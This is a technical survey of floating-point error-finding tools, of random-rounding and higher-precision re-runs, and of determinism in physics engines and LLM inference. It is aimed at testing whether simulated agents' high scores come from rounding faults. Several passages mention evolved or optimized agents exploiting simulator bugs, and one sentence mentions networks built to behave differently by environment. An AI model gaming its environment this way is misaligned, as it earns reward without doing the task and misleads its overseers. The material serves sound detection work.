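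The search can also fail. *Detecting High Floating Point Errors via Ranking Analysis* notes that ATOMU can get trapped in a local maximum. *A Mathematics-Guided Approach to Floating-Point Error Detection* (2025) replaces much of the trial and error with equation solving. For a program that computes sin x − 0.4, the error can be large where this difference approaches zero, so the tool solves sin x − 0.4 = 0 by the Newton–Raphson method. It found 89 faults in 44 of 88 programs, while FPCC, an earlier tool based on condition numbers, found 48 faults in 29 programs. In the cosine example, solving 1 − cos x = 0 this way roughly halves x at each step, so a search starting from x = 1 takes about 27 steps to reach the region where the program returns 0.

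### Solving for bad inputs

*Efficient Generation of Error-Inducing Floating-Point Inputs via Symbolic Execution* (Guo and Rubio-González, 2020) uses a constraint solver for programs with many inputs. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and collects the conditions that lead to each branch. The solver then looks for numbers that satisfy those conditions.

The tool FPGen adds two artificial branches after selected additions and subtractions. In double precision, the program takes one branch if the operands' exponents differ by at least 32, which makes the smaller operand lose most of its bits. It takes the other if the result's exponent is at least 40 below the larger operand's, which indicates severe cancellation. Any input that reaches either branch is a candidate, and FPGen measures its actual error by comparing the program with a more precise version. Because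 the number of possible paths grows very quickly, FPGen fixes some inputs at ordinary values and solves for the rest.

In an example from Guo and Rubio-González, adding −98, −1.2 × 10^-15, 98 and 1.1 × 10^-15 from left to right should give −10^-16. In double precision, adding the second number leaves −98 unchanged, adding 98 then gives 0, and the program returns 1.1 × 10^-15, a relative error of 12. Random testing and S3FP, the tool that contains Chiang and colleagues' method, each tried 1,000 sets of four numbers between −100 and 100 and found no error.

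The full test used 21 programs for sums, matrix calculations and statistics. FPGen found errors in 20 of them, S3FP and random testing each found errors in 13, and ordinary symbolic execution found none. In 15 programs, FPGen found larger errors than every other method. The thresholds of 32 and 40 came from tuning on three of the 21 programs, so the results for the other 18 are a fairer test.

The check for differing exponents would also catch the stuck body, if the tester adjusted the threshold for single precision.

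### Infinity and NaN in closed GPU libraries

Instrumenting operations or solving for branches requires source code, which Nvidia does not publish for many of its GPU libraries. Its GPUs also lack the IEEE 754 status flags. *Finding Inputs that Trigger Floating-Point Exceptions in GPUs via Bayesian Optimization* (2022) introduced Xscope, which needs only to call a function and read its result.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next input where the predicted value is high or very uncertain. Maximizing a function's result can find inputs that produce infinity, and minimizing it can find inputs that produce minus infinity. Subnormal results lie between these extremes, so Xscope transforms the function to make them a maximum or minimum. It also splits the input range into intervals and can sample exponents instead of values.

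Laguna, Tran and Gopalakrishnan (2023), in *Finding inputs that trigger floating-point exceptions in heterogeneous computing via Bayesian optimization*, tested an improved version on 58 functions from Nvidia's library and 81 from Intel's. It found inputs that gave infinity, NaN or subnormal results in 72 per cent of the Nvidia functions and 75 per cent of the Intel functions. They also corrected an error in the 2022 version, which had reported that the exponential function returned minus infinity for some inputs, which is impossible.

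The logarithm of −1 should be NaN, and e^1000 is too large for double precision, so these percentages don't measure how many functions are faulty. Xscope shows which inputs a caller has to exclude. It can miss an overflow inside a function that still returns an ordinary number, as x/(x² + 1) does when x² overflows. Comparing the result with a high-precision reference would reveal the error.

### When the reference is wrong

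Computing a reference result is slow. Zou and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 100 times for 128-bit arithmetic, and the tool their genetic algorithm used slowed programs several hundred times.

The higher-precision version can also be wrong. The GNU C library rounds a number to an integer by adding 6,755,399,441,055,744 and then subtracting it. Double-precision numbers of that size are exactly 1 apart, so the addition removes the fraction. With more bits, the fraction survives and the code no longer rounds. A search that maximizes the difference between the two versions will tend to find such code and report a large error where the original program is right.

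This may explain a disagreement between the two studies of the GNU library. The genetic algorithm study reported relative errors of 2.85 in the function exprel_2 and 0.01 in the gamma function. ATOMU's study found no error above 6 × 10^-11 in exprel_2 or 2 × 10^-14 in the gamma function. The library had changed between the studies, and ATOMU may have missed some errors, but false alarms are also a plausible explanation. *Efficient Global Search for Inputs Triggering High Floating-Point Inaccuracies*, by Yi, Chen and colleagues, also criticized the genetic algorithm for producing many false alarms. A tester should confirm a large error with an independent formula or library before changing the program.

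A reference also cannot reveal errors that it shares with the program. If both use the same time step, or cut off a series after the same term, the resulting error cancels out of the comparison.

### Unreachable inputs and failed searches

Many of the worst inputs are far outside normal use. For 13 of the 42 faulty functions, the input ATOMU found was above 10^11 in magnitude. One was an angle of about 5 × 10^17 radians for the sine function. But an optimizer may be able to reach values that ordinary users never would, as Feldt's aircraft controllers did with huge braking forces. The tester should therefore search within the limits that the code enforces and ignore any that are only assumed.

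A search that finds only small errors is weak evidence that a program has no large ones. Zou and colleagues ran their genetic algorithm and Chiang and colleagues' method on six small programs. On a cosine routine, the genetic algorithm found an error of 92 per cent, whereas the other method found nothing above 1.2 × 10^-16. DEMC missed an error of 31 per cent in the logarithm of the gamma function near x = −2.457, because the condition number of the whole function, which guides its search, is close to 0 there.

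The largest error found is a lower bound on the worst error, provided that the reference is right. Static analysis gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the tester knows the worst error fairly well. A wide gap means that either the search missed an input with a larger error or the static bound is too loose, and further searching can resolve this only by finding such an input.

### Searching over trajectories

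The tools above test numerical routines. Applying the same idea to a whole simulator, as follows, is a proposal, and its examples are constructed.

Each candidate consists of a starting state and a list of actions. The tester runs it once in the simulator's normal precision and once in higher precision, and the objective is

D = total reward in normal precision − total reward in higher precision.

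Both runs must use the same list of actions. If a policy chose the actions during each run, it could react to a tiny difference, and the test would then compare two different behaviours. For a single-precision simulator, a double-precision build is a convenient reference. Otherwise, the tester can use a tool that reruns existing programs with more bits.

Suppose that a body moves in a straight line for 10 seconds, at 240 steps a second, and the reward is the distance it covers. The search covers starting positions up to 200 km from the origin and speeds up to 2 m/s. Beyond 131,072 m, single-precision positions are 15.6 mm apart, so a body at just over 1.875 m/s advances 15.6 mm per step instead of 7.8 mm. It covers 37.5 m instead of about 18.75 m, so D is about 18.75 m, the largest value available. At slightly under 1.875 m/s, the body doesn't move at all, and D is about −18.75 m. Because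 the best speeds are right next to the worst, a search that follows a smooth slope would probably miss them.

A long list of actions makes the search much harder. Hopper has three motors, so an episode of 1,000 steps requires 3,000 numbers. Holding each action for 50 steps reduces this to 60 but misses faults that need faster changes. D may also be the same for nearly all candidates until a fault occurs. The tester can guide the search with measurements from inside the run, such as the largest intermediate value, the number of additions that changed nothing, or how close a contact test came to its threshold.

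Chaotic motion is a bigger problem because when rounding decides which way a robot falls, D can be large even though neither simulation gives the robot an advantage, and the search will select such states. To distinguish them from exploitable faults, the tester can rerun the best candidates from slightly different starting states, as in the translation test, and compare the average rewards in the two precisions. Averaging should remove most of the chance differences in the direction of a fall but preserve the effect of a fault that consistently adds reward. The starting states should be new ones, because the search selected these candidates for being lucky on the old ones.

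Starting states also need limits, because a search that can set every position and velocity freely may start with two bodies inside each other, which the task never allows. Starting from the task's own initial states and searching only over permitted actions is safer, because an agent could then reach whatever the search finds. Adding states saved from earlier training runs also helps, because the search can then begin late in an episode without simulating the earlier steps.

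## Re-running results with random rounding or higher precision

Suppose a search returns a walking robot that covers twice the distance of any other candidate, and nothing in the recording explains why. A tester can repeat the run with slightly different arithmetic, either by making the rounding random or by using more bits. The program, inputs and machine should stay the same, since another machine may round differently. A score that would hold in exact arithmetic should mostly stay the same, whereas one that depends on how particular operations round will probably fall.

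### Random rounding

The CESTAC method, which Jean Vignes developed in 1974, runs a program several times and rounds each inexact result up or down with equal probability. Digits that agree across the runs are probably correct, and the rest are noise.

CADNA, a library that implements CESTAC, keeps three copies of every number and performs each operation on all three before moving on to the next. The first two copies round at random, and the third rounds in the opposite direction to the second. This lets CADNA warn at the operation where significant digits are lost, but it also has to choose one branch for all three copies when the program reaches a conditional.

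*Verificarlo* (Denis, de Oliveira Castro and Petit, 2015) shows how random rounding can go wrong. A program computes b = a² − a², then returns √b + 10 if b is at least 0 and √(−b) + 10 otherwise. The correct answer is 10. In CADNA, random rounding made one of the three copies of b slightly negative, but their average was positive, so all three took the first branch. The square root of the negative copy was NaN, and CADNA reported that the result had no correct digits.

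Monte Carlo arithmetic uses independent runs, each of which chooses its own branches. It replaces a number x with

x + 2^(e−t) ξ,

where 2^e is the first power of two above |x|, t is the number of significant bits to simulate, and ξ is a random number between −1/2 and 1/2. Adding this noise to the result of an operation models rounding, and adding it to the inputs exposes cancellation. On the square-root program, this method estimated nine correct digits.

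Denis and colleagues introduced Verificarlo, a compiler that inserts Monte Carlo arithmetic after optimizing the program, so its estimates reflect the effects of optimization. One example is Kahan's compensated summation, which uses a correction term to recover the digits lost in each addition. Verificarlo estimated 7.3 correct digits for the unoptimized program but 5.8 with -ffast-math, which had removed the correction. CADNA, which works on the source code, reported 7 digits for both.

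Verrou applies random rounding to a finished binary, so the tester doesn't need the source code. According to *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (2020), Verrou can also force every operation to round up, down or towards zero. These modes are a quick first check because each needs only one run.

Denis and colleagues give an example with a counter that starts at −5 × 10^13 and alternately adds a million and subtracts a millionth, 100 million times in all. The exact result is −50. Rounding to nearest gives −0.02, because most of the subtractions are lost to absorption. Rounding down turns each of them into a full spacing and gives about −207,000. (The paper prints ten times that value, but the spacings add up to the smaller one, which also fits the paper's own average.)

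CESTAC fails on this counter. It rounds down half the time even when the exact result is almost equal to the number above, so its runs cluster around −103,686, and CADNA reports three correct digits. Likewise, under CESTAC the stuck body 100 km from the origin would move at about 0.94 m/s, whatever its true speed below 1.875 m/s. Monte Carlo arithmetic does not have this bias, because it is more likely to round down the closer the exact result is to the lower number. Verificarlo's runs averaged −45 with a standard deviation of 44, correctly showing that the result has no reliable digits.

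### Estimating the significant digits

The usual estimate of the number of significant decimal digits is

s = −log₁₀(standard deviation / |mean|).

Here it is for three invented candidates that each scored 100 in the original run:

| Candidate | Rewards in five re-runs | Mean | Standard deviation | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 100 | 1.58 | 1.8 |
| B | 20, 99, 100, 100, 101 | 84 | 35.8 | 0.4 |
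| C | 59, 60, 60, 60, 61 | 60 | 0.71 | 1.9 |

Candidate C has the most significant digits but is the most suspicious, because all its re-runs agree on a reward far below the original. The estimate measures only how well the re-runs agree with one another, so the tester must also compare their rewards with the original one. Candidate B probably fell over once, and a list of its rewards is more informative than s.

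The estimate also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1,000 to all of A's rewards raises s from 1.8 to 2.8, although the robot behaves as before. The standard deviation in reward points is more useful for comparing candidates.

For ordinary numerical results, the estimate can be very accurate. *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Arithmetic* (Sohier, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues, 2018) tested it on a pair of equations whose computed solution loses about half its bits in double precision. The computed value of the first unknown was correct to 28.8 bits, and 10,000 runs of Monte Carlo arithmetic gave an estimate of 28.5 without using the exact solution.

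An estimate of how many digits are accurate needs a safety margin when it comes from only a few runs. If the results follow a normal distribution, CADNA's estimate from three runs guarantees only a 31 per cent chance that a result is accurate to the estimated number of digits, at 95 per cent confidence. Subtracting one decimal digit, as CADNA's users are advised to do, raises this to over 99 per cent. Sohier and colleagues also give a rule that works for any distribution. If 29 runs all agree with a reference value to a certain number of bits, then at least 90 per cent of runs would agree to that many bits, at 95 per cent confidence. To raise the 90 per cent to 99 per cent, 299 runs must all agree.

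All these estimates treat rounding errors as random, which they are not. William Kahan, the main architect of IEEE 754, objected to CESTAC for this reason and constructed a formula whose rounding errors form regular stripes. Françoise Chatelin argued that CESTAC's confidence can be as low as 5 per cent under common conditions, while Chesneaux and Vignes defended the figure of 95 per cent. So s provides evidence about a result but does not bound its error.

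*Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (2026) applies CESTAC to neural network operations and counts any NaN or infinity as having zero significant digits. A re-run that ends in NaN should also count as a failure.

### Shadow values

A shadow value is a second, more precise copy of a number in the program. The tool performs every operation on both copies and reports where they differ.

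FpDebug repeats a compiled program's floating-point calculations in higher precision, with 120 significant bits by default, and points to the instruction that introduced the error. *Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error* (Sanchez-Stern, Panchekha and colleagues, 2017) describes Herbgrind, which uses 1,000 bits and also measures local error, the error an operation would make even if its inputs were as accurate as the format allows. Herbgrind tracks which of these errors reach an output or a branch, and reports the formula responsible and the range of its inputs.

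NSan, which Courbet (2021) developed at Google, adds the shadow calculations during compilation. It shadows single precision with double precision, and double precision with a 128-bit format. It compares the original and shadow values when a value leaves a function or is written to memory, and checks that every comparison in the program has the same outcome for both.

In all three tools, the shadow copy follows the branches of the original program. If a foot touches the floor according to a single-precision contact test, the shadow calculation continues as if there were contact, even if the more precise numbers leave a gap. The shadow reward is therefore not the reward a more precise simulator would give. NSan and Herbgrind can show the first contact test that would have gone the other way, but only a complete re-run in higher precision shows what happens afterwards.

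To re-run a result in higher precision, the tester needs a double-precision build of the simulator or a tool that changes the precision. *RAPTOR* (Hoerold, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that recompiles C, C++ or Fortran programs and can change the precision of the whole program, a file or a function. Its simpler mode converts each result back to the original format, so it can only lower the precision. Its other mode keeps the new format between operations and can raise the precision, but the user has to mark the variables that enter and leave the chosen function. If raising the precision of a single function removes a candidate's advantage, the tester can look for the rounding error in that function.

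Verrou can narrow down the cause too. Sohier and colleagues describe its use on code_aster, a structural-mechanics program of 1.5 million lines. Some randomly rounded runs stopped without a result. Comparing which lines were executed in different runs pointed to a formula that returned a if a and b were equal, and (b − a)/(log b − log a) otherwise. When a and b are almost equal, both differences are mostly rounding error. The fix treats nearly equal values as equal and takes a single logarithm of a/b. Verrou can also search for the cause by switching random rounding on and off in different parts of the program.

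### What the tools need and cost

The slowdowns below come from Courbet's test of a compensated sum of a million numbers, except for Herbgrind's, which Sanchez-Stern and colleagues measured on a set of small programs.

| Tool | What the tester needs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Verificarlo | Source code, recompiled | 40 times per run |
| Verrou | Binary only | 35 times per run |
| FpDebug | Binary only | 477 times, with 64-bit shadow values |
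| Herbgrind | Binary only | 574 times |
| NSan | Source code, recompiled | 2.3 times for single precision, 17 times for double |

To use CADNA, users must replace the usual number types in their source code with CADNA's own. *Floating-point autotuning with customized precisions* (2026) mentions a tool, CADNAIZER, that makes this change automatically for C and C++. It is unclear how much CADNA slows a program, because the timings from Denis and colleagues contradict each other. They imply a slowdown of either about 5 or about 50 times for all three copies together.

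On seven larger scientific programs, NSan ran 10 to 135 times slower than the original code. It also uses four times as much memory. FpDebug could run six of the seven programs, and was 190 to 914 times slower than the original code. The random methods need many runs, but these can be done in parallel. If an episode normally takes 10 seconds to simulate, 30 runs under Verrou would take about three hours of processor time at the slowdown in the table.

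### Chaos or dependence on rounding

Tiny differences keep growing in a chaotic system, so even two accurate runs diverge, as in the translation test. Suppose that differences in a walking robot's position double every 0.2 seconds. An error equal to the gap between adjacent numbers near 1 metre grows to a centimetre in 3.3 seconds in single precision and 9.1 seconds in double precision. By the end of a 20-second episode, the single- and double-precision robots will be doing different things, which is not evidence of an exploit.

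Sohier and colleagues studied a case like this in Europlexus, a program that simulates accidents and explosions. They simulated a vertical column being pressed down until it buckled. The standard program gave the same result every time, but in 100 runs with Monte Carlo arithmetic the column buckled in different directions. Its sideways position had no significant digits, but the heights of its movable points had between 2 and 10 significant bits, because the column shortened in much the same way whichever side it buckled towards. When they moved one point slightly sideways at the start, the column always buckled the same way, and 51 bits agreed.

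For a robot, the outcome should similarly be one that is the same whether the robot falls left or right, such as the distance covered. A tester can also remove an unstable choice by pushing the robot slightly to one side, although this changes the task.

A chaotic program can also contain a real fault. In the molecular simulator GROMACS, Herbgrind found cancellation in the calculation of an angle when four atoms lie almost in a straight line, and the developers confirmed the bug. Herbgrind detected it by measuring local error, the error of each operation on its own. Comparing trajectories would not have revealed it, because chaotic trajectories diverge even without a bug.

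### Comparing distributions of scores

A rule for judging suspicious candidates has to account for chaos, lucky runs and the effect of altered arithmetic on every candidate. The rule below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. The evidence for the tools comes from numerical and engineering programs, not trained agents.

The tester chooses five ordinary solutions as controls and draws 30 new starting states close to the original one. The tester then runs the candidate and each control twice from every state, once in normal arithmetic and once in altered arithmetic. A solution's loss is its average score in normal arithmetic minus its average score in altered arithmetic. The excess loss is the candidate's loss minus the average loss of the controls. The tester flags the candidate if its excess loss is more than half of its lead over the best control, measured in normal arithmetic.

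If the candidate has already lost its lead in normal arithmetic from the new starting states, the original run was lucky. The candidate may have exploited rounding at that particular starting state, but it has no general advantage to explain.

Suppose that the lead is 20 points and that chaos gives each solution's scores a standard deviation of 15. If all runs are independent, the chance of a flag is as follows:

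| True excess loss | 5 starting states | 30 starting states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 32% | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 68% | 88% |
| 20 | 83% | 99% |

The first row gives the false alarms, and the last row shows that a test with 30 starting states rarely misses a candidate whose whole lead comes from rounding. A candidate usually passes if only a quarter of its lead comes from rounding. A tester who checks 100 candidates whose leads don't depend on rounding still has about a 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so the tester should retest any flagged candidate with new starting states.

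A solution that doesn't exploit rounding errors can also lose points if it needs unusual precision, as when a robot balances on a narrow edge. Random rounding can produce errors of almost the full spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers, twice the usual maximum, and may disturb the robot more than the controls. The tester can repeat the comparison in normal arithmetic while applying tiny random forces to the robot. If these forces cause the same loss, the solution is fragile, and its dependence on rounding is unproven.

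Controls that use the same exploit can hide it. Candidates from the same evolutionary search may all descend from the first one that exploited the fault, so at least some controls should come from separate searches or be written by a programmer.

Random rounding also misses faults that a change in the last bit doesn't affect, such as a force that overflows. A more precise format with a wider exponent range may prevent a floating-point overflow, but neither method changes integer arithmetic, which may have caused the false zero in Feldt's landing simulator.

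### When higher precision misleads

A re-run at higher precision can't reveal an error that both runs share, such as the time-stepping error behind Karl Sims's fast swimmers. A numerically poor formula can also fail at both precisions. At x = 10^-18, (1 − cos x)/x² gives 0 instead of about 1/2 even in NSan's 128-bit format, so NSan would report no difference.

Part of the program may also stay in low precision. RAPTOR skips precompiled libraries with a warning. NSan starts a new shadow value from any number such a library returns, so its comparison misses errors made inside the library. If a physics engine calls a precompiled collision library, an unchanged score in the re-run gives no evidence about rounding in the collision tests.

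Checking the library's internal code can cause false alarms, because code written for one format can give wrong results in another, as the rounding trick in the GNU C library does. In one of Courbet's tests, all 140 of FpDebug's warnings came from inside the mathematical library. In the compensated sum, FpDebug reported a relative error of about 10^28 in the correction term, although the sum was accurate. NSan avoids many of these false alarms by computing the shadow of a single-precision cosine with the double-precision cosine function.

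Some programs take different steps when the precision changes. Hoerold and colleagues simulated a shock wave with a program that refines its grid where the solution looks rough. With only 4 to 6 bits after the leading bit, the result was about as accurate as with 20, because the program had refined many more blocks of the grid. A simulator that adjusts its own time step could similarly hide a rounding error by taking shorter steps, so the tester should check that both runs used the same steps.

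Finally, testing in higher precision can hide a fault that remains in the deployed program. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues found a controller that was supposed to run for 10 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. In double precision, adding 0.2 fifty times gives slightly less than 10, so the loop ran 51 times instead of 50. With more bits but the same stored value for 0.2, the sum slightly exceeds 10 and the loop stops on time. A tester who ran only the more precise version would conclude that the controller was correct. The developers fixed the fault by counting steps as whole numbers and multiplying the count by 0.2 in the loop condition, which gives the right number of steps in the program's own precision.

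## Replaying a verified trajectory on another machine

Suppose a tester checks a simulated robot's run and finds no collisions. A colleague then starts the same simulator on another computer, from the same state and with the same motor commands, and the robot clips a wall. Both computers work correctly, but at some step they rounded a result differently, and the difference grew until it changed the outcome. The tester's check holds for the recorded run but not for the run on the second computer.

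Chaotic motion amplifies even the smallest difference, so two machines have to agree on every bit, or their trajectories may separate within seconds.

### Why the same inputs give different bits

IEEE 754 specifies the result of each basic operation. Two machines with the same rounding and underflow settings therefore get the same bits if they perform the same operations in the same order. Their results can differ when a compiler, library, processor or thread scheduler changes the operations or their order. The numerical examples below are made up and use single precision.

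A fused multiply-add computes a + b × c with one rounding instead of two. For x = 1 + 2^-12, the exact square is 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24, which ordinary multiplication rounds to 1 + 2^-11. Subtracting 1 + 2^-11 then gives 0, but doing both steps with a fused instruction gives 2^-24. If the program tests whether the result is positive, the two versions take different branches. According to Box2D (2024), a post by the developer of the Box2D physics engine, some processors lack these instructions and compilers differ in when they use them.

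Older 32-bit programs had similar trouble because they often used the x87 unit, whose extended-precision registers can hold 64 significant bits. With a = 16,777,216, (a + 1) − a is 0 in single precision but 1 if the intermediate sum stays in such a register. If the compiler frees the register by storing the sum in memory as a single-precision number, the result is 0 again, so a change elsewhere in the program can change the result. Programs for 64-bit processors normally round each result to its declared format.

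Options such as -ffast-math let a compiler reorder additions, and two compilers may choose different orders. Box2D's developer advises against ever using these options. With Microsoft's compiler, he found no significant gain in speed and a noticeable loss of accuracy.

Mathematical functions other than the square root can return different results in different libraries. In Box2D's tests, the single-precision sine and cosine matched on every compiler and processor, but atan2f, which converts a pair of coordinates to an angle, did not.

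Vector instructions process several numbers at once, in separate lanes. Suppose a program adds sixteen numbers, 16,777,216 followed by fifteen 1s. The exact sum is 16,777,231, but adding them one at a time gives 16,777,216, because absorption removes every 1. With four lanes, the first lane still loses its 1s, but the other three each reach 4 before the program combines the lanes, so the total is 16,777,228. With eight lanes, the total is 16,777,230.

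Threads can change the order of operations from one run to the next, even on one machine. In a multithreaded physics engine, several threads find new contacts and add them to a shared list, whose order depends on which thread finishes first. A lock or atomic operation stops two threads from writing to the same place at the same time but doesn't fix the order. In the Nvidia forum thread *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap*, a user describes simulations that diverged only with multithreading on.

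The order in which an engine processes contacts can affect the result even in exact arithmetic. Many engines process contacts one at a time, each time adjusting the velocities that the next contact uses, and stop before the solution has fully converged.

Parallel sums on graphics processors vary between runs if threads add to a shared total as they finish. Adding in a fixed pattern prevents this, but a library may choose a different pattern on a processor with more cores.

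Replays can also diverge for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Jolt Physics, another engine, provides its own sorting and hashing functions because the standard C++ versions differ between platforms. For instance, if two contacts have equal sorting keys, different libraries may put them in a different order.

### What the physics engines promise

The engines' documentation makes quite different promises:

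| Engine | What repeats exactly | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Box2D 3.1 | Runs on different processors, compilers and thread counts | Same order of creation; no fast-math or fused multiply-add |
| Rapier | By default, runs on one machine; optionally, runs across machines | Same versions of Rapier and the compiler; same order of creation |
| Jolt | Runs with the same calls in the same order; optionally, runs across machines | The cross-platform option makes it about 8% slower |
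| MuJoCo | Steps from the same complete state | The state includes the solver's starting guess |
| PhysX | Runs on the same hardware and version | Rigid bodies and jointed mechanisms only |

Box2D has supported cross-platform determinism since version 3.1. It is on by default and has no noticeable effect on speed. To keep contacts in a fixed order without sorting them, each thread marks the contacts it finds in its own bit array, and the main thread merges the arrays. Deleting all the bodies and adding them again can still change the outcome because the engine reuses storage slots in a different order, so a tester should create a new world for each replay.

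To get matching results from Rapier on different machines, users must turn on its enhanced-determinism option, and the processors must follow IEEE 754-2008. Rapier's *Determinism* also warns that two machines may start from different states if a user computes an initial position with the platform's own sine function, so users should call the one Rapier supplies. The enhanced-determinism option doesn't work with Rapier's eight-lane mode, whose results form a separate group. Rapier's browser version, which runs as WebAssembly (a portable machine code), is fully deterministic across platforms without any option.

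Jolt's developers verify each build on several architectures, but say the cross-platform option is less tested than other features because it is hard to verify.

The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual states that "MuJoCo simulations are deterministic", but a replay from the middle of a run also needs the previous step's accelerations, not just positions and velocities, because the constraint solver starts from them. Starting from zero instead usually has no perceptible effect on that step, but it can change the last bits and eventually the trajectory. Gymnasium's documentation notes that MuJoCo's behaviour also changes slightly between releases because the order of operations changes.

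Isaac Lab is a robot-training framework built on PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine. Its *Reproducibility and Determinism* page says that results can vary with the hardware and that PhysX does not guarantee reproducible results for cloth or soft bodies. Nvidia's *Known Physics Limitations* adds that a replay from a state saved while bodies are in contact may not match the original run, because PhysX keeps internal contact data that users cannot save. Nvidia recommends restarting from the beginning.

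Adding an object can also affect the simulation. According to a PhysX code comment quoted by Blue_man (2017) in an Unreal Engine forum, PhysX guarantees the same behaviour only if the same objects are created in the same order, though it has a slower mode with stronger guarantees. A tester who adds a visible marker to a replay should make sure that it isn't a physical body.

A promise that a physics engine gives repeatable results may not cover the product that uses it. Unity uses Box2D for 2D physics, but Unity's help page says to expect repeatable results only on the same machine. Godot Rapier's *Determinism* describes an add-on that makes Godot's physics deterministic but not other parts of the game engine, such as the tree of scene objects.

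### Variation in a driving simulator

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured how consistently CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine 4, reproduced results with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. Vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints at a T-junction in six scenarios. They ran each scenario 1,000 times on the same computer while other programs loaded its processor and graphics card by up to 95 per cent.

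They recorded each position every 0.1 seconds and calculated the standard deviation across runs. The table gives the largest value for any vehicle or pedestrian at any time. The last column leaves out everything after a collision and all runs with a load above 75 per cent.

| Scenario | All results | Restricted results |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
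| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Below 10^-9 cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Below 10^-9 cm | Below 10^-9 cm |

The tiny values are probably rounding error from calculating the deviation itself, since Unreal Engine 4 stores positions in single precision, which normally can't represent such small differences.

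Chance and colleagues proposed accepting deviations of up to 1 cm. They argued that a limit of 1 metre would be too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss, while 10^-12 metres would flag harmless differences. In scenarios without collisions, the deviation exceeded 1 cm only when the load was above 75 per cent. When a vehicle hit something, the deviation exceeded 1 cm at every load. In the pedestrian collision, a second car that was not involved also began to vary about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend ending a test at the first collision and keeping the load at or below 75 per cent.

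They suspected that thread scheduling caused the variation. Giving the simulator a higher priority reduced the variation at 75 per cent load but did not remove it, and tying the simulator to one processor core improved the results by only about 2 per cent. In earlier tests, Unreal's settings for determinism had made no significant difference.

A set of 1,000 runs can meet the 1 cm limit on standard deviation even if a few runs are far off. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were more than about 10 cm off. If those three had been exactly 10 cm off, the standard deviation would have been 0.55 cm, which passes. A single run 30 cm off would also pass if the rest agreed. A tester who cares about single failures should instead limit the largest difference between any two runs.

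The study used one computer, so it measured variation between runs, not between machines. Its figures are specific to that hardware and those versions of CARLA and Unreal.

### Learned policies in the loop

A learned policy adds another program whose output may vary. For example, language models often give different text for the same prompt even at a setting called temperature 0. The text should be the same at this setting because the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word).

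Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, an AI company, investigated the reason in 2025 and argued that the main cause is the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Many people had blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but a typical pass through a language model contains no sums that depend on which thread finishes first.

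Batch size can change a model's output because GPU kernels often split their sums differently for small and large batches to keep the processor busy, and this changes the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference* explains that two runs of the same prompt can then give tokens slightly different scores and diverge. In bfloat16, for example, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so if the two best tokens have nearly equal scores in that range, one rounding difference can change which is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

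*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 distinct outputs from 1,000 identical runs. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all the outputs matched. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent, though this will vary with the model, hardware and kernel quality.

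The same differences can disturb training. Reinforcement learning on a language model often uses one program to generate text and another to compute the weight updates. If their arithmetic differs, the second program assigns slightly different probabilities to the text than the first did, so the model learns from text sampled from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. According to UNC Charlotte's lecture slides on He's work, this mismatch made training unstable unless the researchers reweighted the samples to correct for it. When both programs gave identical results, training was stable without the correction.

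A robot policy can have the same problem if it controls thousands of simulated robots in one batch during training and a single robot afterwards. Each motor command may differ only in its last bits, but the physics can amplify the difference. These differences are accidental, but an attacker can also build a network that behaves differently in different deployment environments. A tester should record both the commands and the observations, in order to replay the physics without the policy and test the policy separately on the recorded observations.

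### Finding the first difference

A tester can locate the cause of a mismatch by hashing the simulator's state at each step. A hash is a short number computed from a longer string of bits, and changing even one of those bits almost always changes the hash. Storing a 64-bit hash for each step of a 10-second run at 240 steps a second takes about 19 kilobytes.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Save the program itself, its compiler settings, the processor model, the thread count, all random seeds, the starting state and every input. Store the numbers as raw bits, because decimal text may round them.
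2. After each step, store a hash of everything that affects the next one. For MuJoCo, that includes the previous accelerations.
3. Repeat the run on the first machine, with different numbers of threads. If the hashes already differ, the cause is not the second machine.
4. Replay the run on the second machine and find the first step whose hash differs.
5. Run that step again on both machines, logging the intermediate values, and find the first one that differs.

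A tester who hashes only positions may detect a difference late, because it can start in a velocity or inside the solver. The hash should leave out unused bytes between variables, because their contents may be arbitrary.

Jolt's sample application can perform the third step automatically. One setting makes it record the state before each simulation step, then rewind and repeat that step to check that the result is the same. This detects variation between runs on one machine, but not differences between machines.

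For the fifth step, MuJoCo and Jolt let the tester restore a saved state just before the mismatch. Box2D can't restore its full internal state, and PhysX can't when bodies are in contact, so in those cases the tester has to replay from the beginning and turn on logging at the right step. The tester can narrow the search by hashing the results of collision detection, the force calculation and the constraint solver separately.

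Jolt has a logging option for finding such faults. In the GitHub discussion *Cross platform determinism issue (Windows - Linux)*, a reply recommends printing every floating-point value in hexadecimal, comparing the logs in a diff tool, and adding more output around the first difference. One user traced a mismatch between Windows and Linux to a single byte in the distance between two touching bodies.

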